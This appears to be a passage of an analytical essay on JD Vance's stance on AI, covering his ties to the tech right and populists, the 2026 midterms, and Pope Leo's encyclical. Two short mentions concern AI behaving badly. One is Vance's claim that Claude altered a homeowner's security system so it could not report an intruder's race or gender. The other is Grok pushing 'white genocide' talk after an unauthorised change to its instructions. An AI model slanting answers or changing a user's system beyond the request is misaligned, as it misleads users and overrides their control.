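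The accord is also awkward for Vance's argument about regulatory capture, because it could lead to rules made in much the way he warned the Senate about in 2024. It is voluntary, so it puts no burden on start-ups for now, but according to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later. If Congress did so, practices that six of the industry's most powerful companies had accepted for themselves would become compulsory for everyone else, and a start-up might struggle to pay for the same audits.

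Bannon had said earlier in the month that he wanted Trump to act on AI by executive order. Trump signed one on 29 September, but it directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House (2026), in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*). It also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The October 2025 statement that Bannon signed had called for a ban on superintelligence, and the government now used almost the same word for every AI system, including chatbots.

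Vance gained a more formal role a few days later, when Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Vance's membership makes it harder to see him as uninvolved in what the administration does next.

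### Weapons, surveillance and faith

Some of Vance's warnings go well beyond anything the tech right says. In 2026 he told Air Force Academy graduates that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines". To turn that statement into policy, the Pentagon would have to adopt a stricter rule than its 2012 directive, which required that weapons let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and allowed some autonomous weapons after a senior review.

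Vance has also listed surveillance among the risks of AI, but the administration buys surveillance technology. In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave Palantir, which Thiel co-founded, a $30 million contract for software to help the agency find and deport immigrants. Many populists want those deportations, so a general limit on government surveillance would divide them too.

Vance sounds least like Silicon Valley when he talks about AI in religious terms. On a podcast with Bryce Crawford, a Christian broadcaster, he said he sensed "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies. He mentioned a burial ceremony for a retired AI model and called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) suggests he may have had in mind a 2025 funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Fans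 held that funeral, so it is poor evidence about the company.

Vance, who is Catholic, told Douthat in 2025 that the Church was equipped to give full moral leadership on AI and the government was not. Pope Leo XIV took up the subject in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. If Vance still holds his 2025 view, he can call a use of AI satanic and leave priests to discourage it. Some social conservatives, however, want the government to set legal limits on companion chatbots.

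### The charge of political bias

Vance gave his Samford speech on 1 December 2026, a month after the Republicans' midterm losses, which PBS News' *Vance tells GOP to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026) calls a "historic defeat". He said that the creators of virtually every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", were extremely secular and extremely progressive. He argued that without accountability to the public, they would build their worldview into every answer. He also said that worry about robots taking jobs was distracting people from a present threat to free speech (webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026)). Zimmermann's *Vance warns of political bias in AI models* (2026) also centres on free speech. Some commentators regard such warnings as preparation for a presidential campaign.

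As evidence, Vance said that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. Even if this happened as he described, one incident with one product cannot support his claim about nearly every model. The Gemini pictures of 2024 were a better example because millions of people could see them and Google withdrew the feature.

His exception for Musk is harder to defend. Molloy (2026), in *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias*, calls Musk "the one guy who's been caught doing it". In May 2025 Musk's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. The incident supports Vance's fear that whoever controls a model can slant its answers, but it involves the developer he was most willing to excuse. Altman had expressed much the same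 fear in September, warning against one person or company using powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone else.

Political bias is the complaint that has led most directly to policy, although the main measure came well before the speech. Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* (2025) reports that Trump signed an order in July 2025 to keep "woke" AI out of federal contracts. The December 2025 order on state laws made a similar argument against Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, claiming that it might force models to give false answers. Both measures suited the tech right, because the first affected only what the government buys and the second attacked a regulation.

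At Samford, Vance asked of AI systems, "who do they answer to?" Populists could take the question as a call for legal control over the companies. But the First Amendment restrains the government, not private firms, so a law restricting which political views developers' chatbots may express would face a free-speech challenge.

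## Whom commentators think his position serves

Commentators have drawn four conclusions about whom Vance's position serves, based on much the same speeches. Some think he serves both the populist right and the tech right, while others think he serves the investors who funded him. A third group thinks he is serving his own campaign for 2028, and a fourth thinks no politician can serve both camps for long.

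### Both camps at once

Wynton Hall of Breitbart, a populist news site, defends Vance's own answer, which he calls "techno-populist". His case depends on AI raising wages, which is far from certain. Mead, a foreign-policy scholar at the conservative Hudson Institute, makes a better version of this case because he explains what each side could gain even if AI takes jobs.

Mead argues that technology companies can make concessions to populists that older Republican businesses could not. Retailers wanted cheap imports, builders wanted immigrant labour, and manufacturers feared unions. A software company imports few goods and employs a small, well-paid workforce, so it can accept tariffs, border controls and even strong private-sector unions. If scarce labour pushes wages up, other employers will spend more on automation, which technology companies sell. Both camps also oppose the professional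 class. Mead expects AI to shrink bureaucracies and make lawyers, professors and doctors cheaper, which would help the working-class voters who pay for their services.

Mead also cites a precedent from the Civil War, when a Republican Congress supported the railroads and mining companies and gave farmers nearly free land under the Homestead Act. But he concedes that technology leaders have yet to find anything comparable to that land to offer, and he expects automation to cut blue-collar jobs, at least at first. His account therefore better explains why the tech right would want an alliance with populists than why populists would want one.

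### The tech right's man

The bluntest accusation comes from Chronicles, a paleoconservative magazine (nationalist and hostile to big business). It wrote in late 2025 that Vance and Andreessen had "identical views on AI" and that Vance was only slightly better at hiding them. It cited Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris and his part in the Rockbridge Network, a private group of donors and political operatives that, by the magazine's account, he and Thiel founded in 2019. Chris Buskirk, who runs Rockbridge, says every society has either an "extractive" or a "productive" elite. He and his allies also opened a Washington club that charges $500,000 to join. Chronicles adds that Palantir has won at least $300 million in new business since Trump's re-election, though it acknowledges that this may be luck.

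Membership of the same network shows that Andreessen can reach Vance, but not that they agree. The word "identical" is also harder to defend now, because Andreessen mocked the pope's appeal to AI developers, whereas Vance told NBC in May 2026 that what he had read of the pope's encyclical on AI sounded "very profound". Chronicles could reply that Vance's praise is the mask it warned about. But if it counts agreement with Andreessen as proof and dismisses disagreement as a disguise, nothing Vance says could be evidence against the charge.

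The centre-left think tank Third Way made a more careful case before the 2024 election in *Who Has JD Vance's Ear on AI and Should We Be Concerned?* (2024), which profiles Thiel, Sacks, Andreessen and Schmidt. The paper points out that breaking up the largest companies and leaving start-ups alone is a coherent philosophy that also profits start-up investors. It leaves open whether Vance's support for it was "principled or self-serving".

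Third Way expected Vance to represent these investors inside a Trump White House, since Trump had no settled view of AI and had recently called it "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". But Sacks got a White House job himself, and Trump became as keen on AI as any of the investors. Gizmodo's *With the Flames of Hell Licking at His Feet, JD Vance Ponders*, a hostile piece from May 2026, says that Thiel doesn't necessarily need Vance while he has Trump.

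Not all critics on the left think Vance sides with investors. The socialist writer Gilbert Achcar calls him a "consummate far-right ideologue" in Jacobin's *Trump's Midterm Rout Didn't End the Threat From J. D. Vance* (2026) and stresses his personal ties to Bannon and Carlson. Achcar also criticises Vance for talking about the cost of living while fully endorsing Trump's tariffs and a budget that favoured the rich. On this view, Vance can fail workers even if he isn't following Silicon Valley's instructions.

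Vance's funding history is the best evidence for the charge, but it is hard to interpret. Donors look for candidates who already agree with them, so Vance's agreement with Thiel doesn't show that Thiel changed Vance's mind. Thiel's ideas impressed Vance a decade before Thiel paid for his Senate race, which is some evidence that they already agreed. But Vance's five years in venture capital could also have shaped his views.

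Vance took an investment from Schmidt and still called for the break-up of Google, Schmidt's old company. This is only a small test of his independence from his backers, because Thiel and Andreessen stood to gain from a weaker Google, so he was opposing one backer while agreeing with others. An AI rule that all his backers opposed would be a much better test.

Thiel has tried to influence Vance. *JD Vance's Top Donor Suggests Pope Leo XIV is Tool of Antichrist* (Hale, 2025), from a left-leaning newsletter about the pope, reports that Thiel said in a leaked lecture that he had urged Vance to ignore the pope on moral questions and simply pray for him. Vance's praise for the encyclical six months later suggests that he didn't entirely take the advice. But donors can matter without changing anyone's mind, because if Thiel funds candidates who already share his views, more of them will reach office.

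### Doubts timed for 2028

Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, dismisses Vance's doubts about AI as a "half-skeptical act" and presents that act as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. The article appeared in Salon, a left-leaning magazine, six days after Vance compared the AI companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse. Galbraith's reading holds only if Vance wants the presidency, voters are turning against AI, and his doubts grew as they became useful.

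Vance has reason to worry about the Republican nomination. In *Vance's Next Move?*, Day (2026) cites a May 2026 AtlasIntel survey in which 45.4 per cent of Republicans backed Secretary of State Marco Rubio and 29.6 per cent backed Vance, though other polls still had Vance ahead. Day, who writes for The American Conservative, adds that Vance has been suspected for years of being "a cynical power seeker" with few beliefs.

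The evidence about voters is strong, at least on data centres. In August, the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026) reported a Gallup survey in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed having one built in their area, with broad agreement across the political spectrum. In November, Democrats won control of Congress, and the super PACs that campaigned for faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio. Jon Husted, who had taken over Vance's Senate seat in Ohio, also lost.

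Some claims about how much AI swayed voters go too far. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters". That figure means little without the share of boosters among all House Republicans. If the share was 80 per cent, for example, about 12 of the 15 would have been boosters even if AI had no effect on the vote.

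Individual races are more persuasive evidence, but it is hard to separate AI from the cost of living in them. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews unseated a Republican senator with advertisements that called the senator "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about Trump's data centre than about household costs. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, thinks data centres played a part in a surprise Democratic win in southern New Jersey. The White House seems to have noticed the voters' mood. Three days after the vote, it cancelled a panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Huang (Rowe, 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*).

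If Vance is courting these voters, his choice of subjects is odd. They were angry about data centres, but his best-known complaints are about political bias, inequality and the spiritual atmosphere at AI companies. He also missed an obvious chance to raise AI on 4 November, the day after the election, when he posted four lessons from the defeat: end the war with Iran, focus on the cost of living, put America first and change the relationship with Israel. He made AI a major theme at Samford University four weeks later, so he may just have been slow to take up the issue.

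The timing of his doubts is mixed evidence too. He told Douthat in May 2025 that the Church, not the government, should lead on the morality of AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026). That was a year before the Gallup survey, so he was not reacting to it. But the remark carried no political risk for him, because he did not call on the government or the companies to do anything.

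Sincere doubt would be easier to recognise if Vance had acted on it at some political risk. He could have backed a rule that Andreessen opposed, or applied his complaint about biased models to Musk's as well. He had a good chance in May 2026, when Trump came close to signing an order that could have given the government more power over AI systems, but backed out after Sacks and others objected. POLITICO Magazine's *Does JD Vance Have to Choose Between Pope Leo and Peter Thiel?* recounts the reversal but doesn't describe Vance taking either side.

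The best evidence that Vance is sincerely worried about AI is his warning to AI executives about Mythos on a call in April 2026, when he reportedly told them that the model scared him. The warning was private, so it could win him votes only if someone leaked it, and the executives had little wish to hear it. Political ambition does not rule out sincerity, because Vance may be worried about AI and also know that many voters are.

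### Pope Leo, Thiel and what a person is

John Ehrett thinks the alliance Vance is trying to lead was bound to fail. Writing in The New Atlantis from a socially conservative standpoint, he begins with a hopeful speech from February 2025 by Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. She argued that technology could help families by making it easier to work from home and lowering the cost of education. A year later, Ehrett saw wider access to abortion pills, more online gambling and a new interest in eugenics in Silicon Valley. He blames "rival visions of human personhood", in which social conservatives see people as creatures with limits and technologists want to overcome limits. The two sides could ignore this difference in many debates about technology, but he thinks AI exposed it.

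Michael Toscano, the social conservative who complained about the race with China, gives an example of what Ehrett means. He told POLITICO Magazine that a machine with the appearance of consciousness is "intrinsically godlike". Michelle Stephens, who runs a Christian group for technology workers and counts Thiel as a friend, called such worries "absolutely crazy". In her view, any machine is a human creation and no threat to belief in God.

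Ehrett shows that social conservatives have been losing, but not that their losses were inevitable. A stronger faction might have won concessions on gambling and abortion pills, which are matters of policy. Coalitions also survive deep disagreements when each side gets enough of what it wants, as the farmers and railroads Mead describes did. And people's views of AI don't always follow their religion. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who identifies as an atheist, spoke at the launch of the pope's encyclical, while some Christians in Silicon Valley rejected it. Anna Rowlands, a British theologian who also spoke there, expected it to frustrate both people who want growth without limits and people who are "radically pessimistic" about technology.

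Vance feels this conflict personally because he is a Catholic whose most important patron, Peter Thiel, has been attacking Pope Leo. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in July 2026, Thiel said that Leo was indirectly working for the Chinese Communists, since regulating AI would slow America down. He then wrote an article called "The Pope and the Antichrist" (Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*). Hale (2026) reports in *A Useful Idiot for the Chinese Communists* that Thiel attacked the pope again in Berlin on 24 September, and that Vance had not commented by the next day.

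Christopher Hale, who writes the newsletter, told POLITICO Magazine that Vance was attempting an "impossibility" by courting both the Silicon Valley right that had launched his career and the Catholic right he would need in a presidential race. Stephen Schneck, a Catholic activist and an ally of Joe Biden, accused Vance of choosing which parts of the encyclical to recognise. Schneck also thought Vance would lose other voters if he identified himself too closely with the Church.

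Vance has so far avoided choosing between Pope Leo and the tech right. He told NBC that moral principles never change but the way people apply them does, which lets him admire the encyclical without accepting its policies. This will work until he has to take a position on a particular law. Sacks has already said that the pope wants to "hand governments sweeping power over AI development", so supporting a strict AI law would please Leo and anger the tech right.

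### What the camps' leaders say about him

The leaders of both camps have mostly praised Vance, though seldom for his views on AI. Bannon told Politico in March 2024 that Vance was at the nerve centre of the populist movement. In 2025 Bannon called Thiel's company Palantir "really the villain" in AI and accused the leaders of Rockbridge, who are in Thiel's circle, of "avarice", but Chronicles noted that he was not yet willing to attack Vance himself. A populist who thinks Vance belongs to Thiel would have to explain that restraint.

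Musk called Vance an "excellent decision" when Trump chose him on 15 July 2024. On 5 June 2025, during his quarrel with Trump over spending in the budget, Musk replied "Yes" to a post saying that Congress should impeach Trump and that Vance should replace him. Sacks also welcomed the choice of Vance in July 2024, praising him as a patriot who would know which wars to avoid.

Andreessen's actions show his opinion most clearly. He backed Vance's firm and hosted Vance's March 2025 speech, and Third Way reports that he and Thiel lobbied for Vance's selection in 2024. Of the four men, he has the most direct business interest in Vance's AI policy, because his firm invests in the start-ups that light regulation is supposed to help.

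### Two limits on these readings

A statement that both camps welcome can't show which one Vance serves. His Trojan horse remark would be evidence that he serves the tech right only if a vice president who served the tech right would be more likely to make it than one who served the populists. Most of what Vance says about AI companies would be equally likely from either.

*Can JD Vance Bridge the Tech-MAGA Divide?* (2025) described Vance as "surprisingly mum" early in 2025, while Musk and Andreessen's side fought with Bannon's. His silences are also hard to interpret, since he might have been protecting his donors, protecting his voters, or avoiding a fight he couldn't win.

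The other limit comes from his office, because a vice president rarely contradicts the president in public. On the war with Iran, for example, Trump first urged Iranians to overthrow their government, then issued a list of aims that left out regime change. Vance's public account followed that list, and he called the regime's fate "incidental" to Trump's main objective (Michigan Public (2026)). His public statements alone would have suggested that he supported the war, yet Day cites media reports that he had argued against it in private.

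The same may be true of AI. Jon Stokes, who co-founded an AI and media company, told POLITICO Magazine that Trump's position on AI probably constrained Vance more than the Church's did. When Vance praised cooperation with AI companies on 29 September, he was presenting Trump's policy at Trump's event, and almost any vice president would have done the same. His Samford warning about AI and inequality is better evidence of his own views, because Trump says nothing similar.

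Loyalty to Trump has constrained Vance less since the election. In his post of 4 November, Vance called for an end to Trump's war and a different relationship with Israel, which Achcar describes as a break with the president. Vance is evidently willing to disagree with Trump in public when he thinks it worthwhile, so loyalty is now a weaker explanation for his failure to propose stricter rules on AI.
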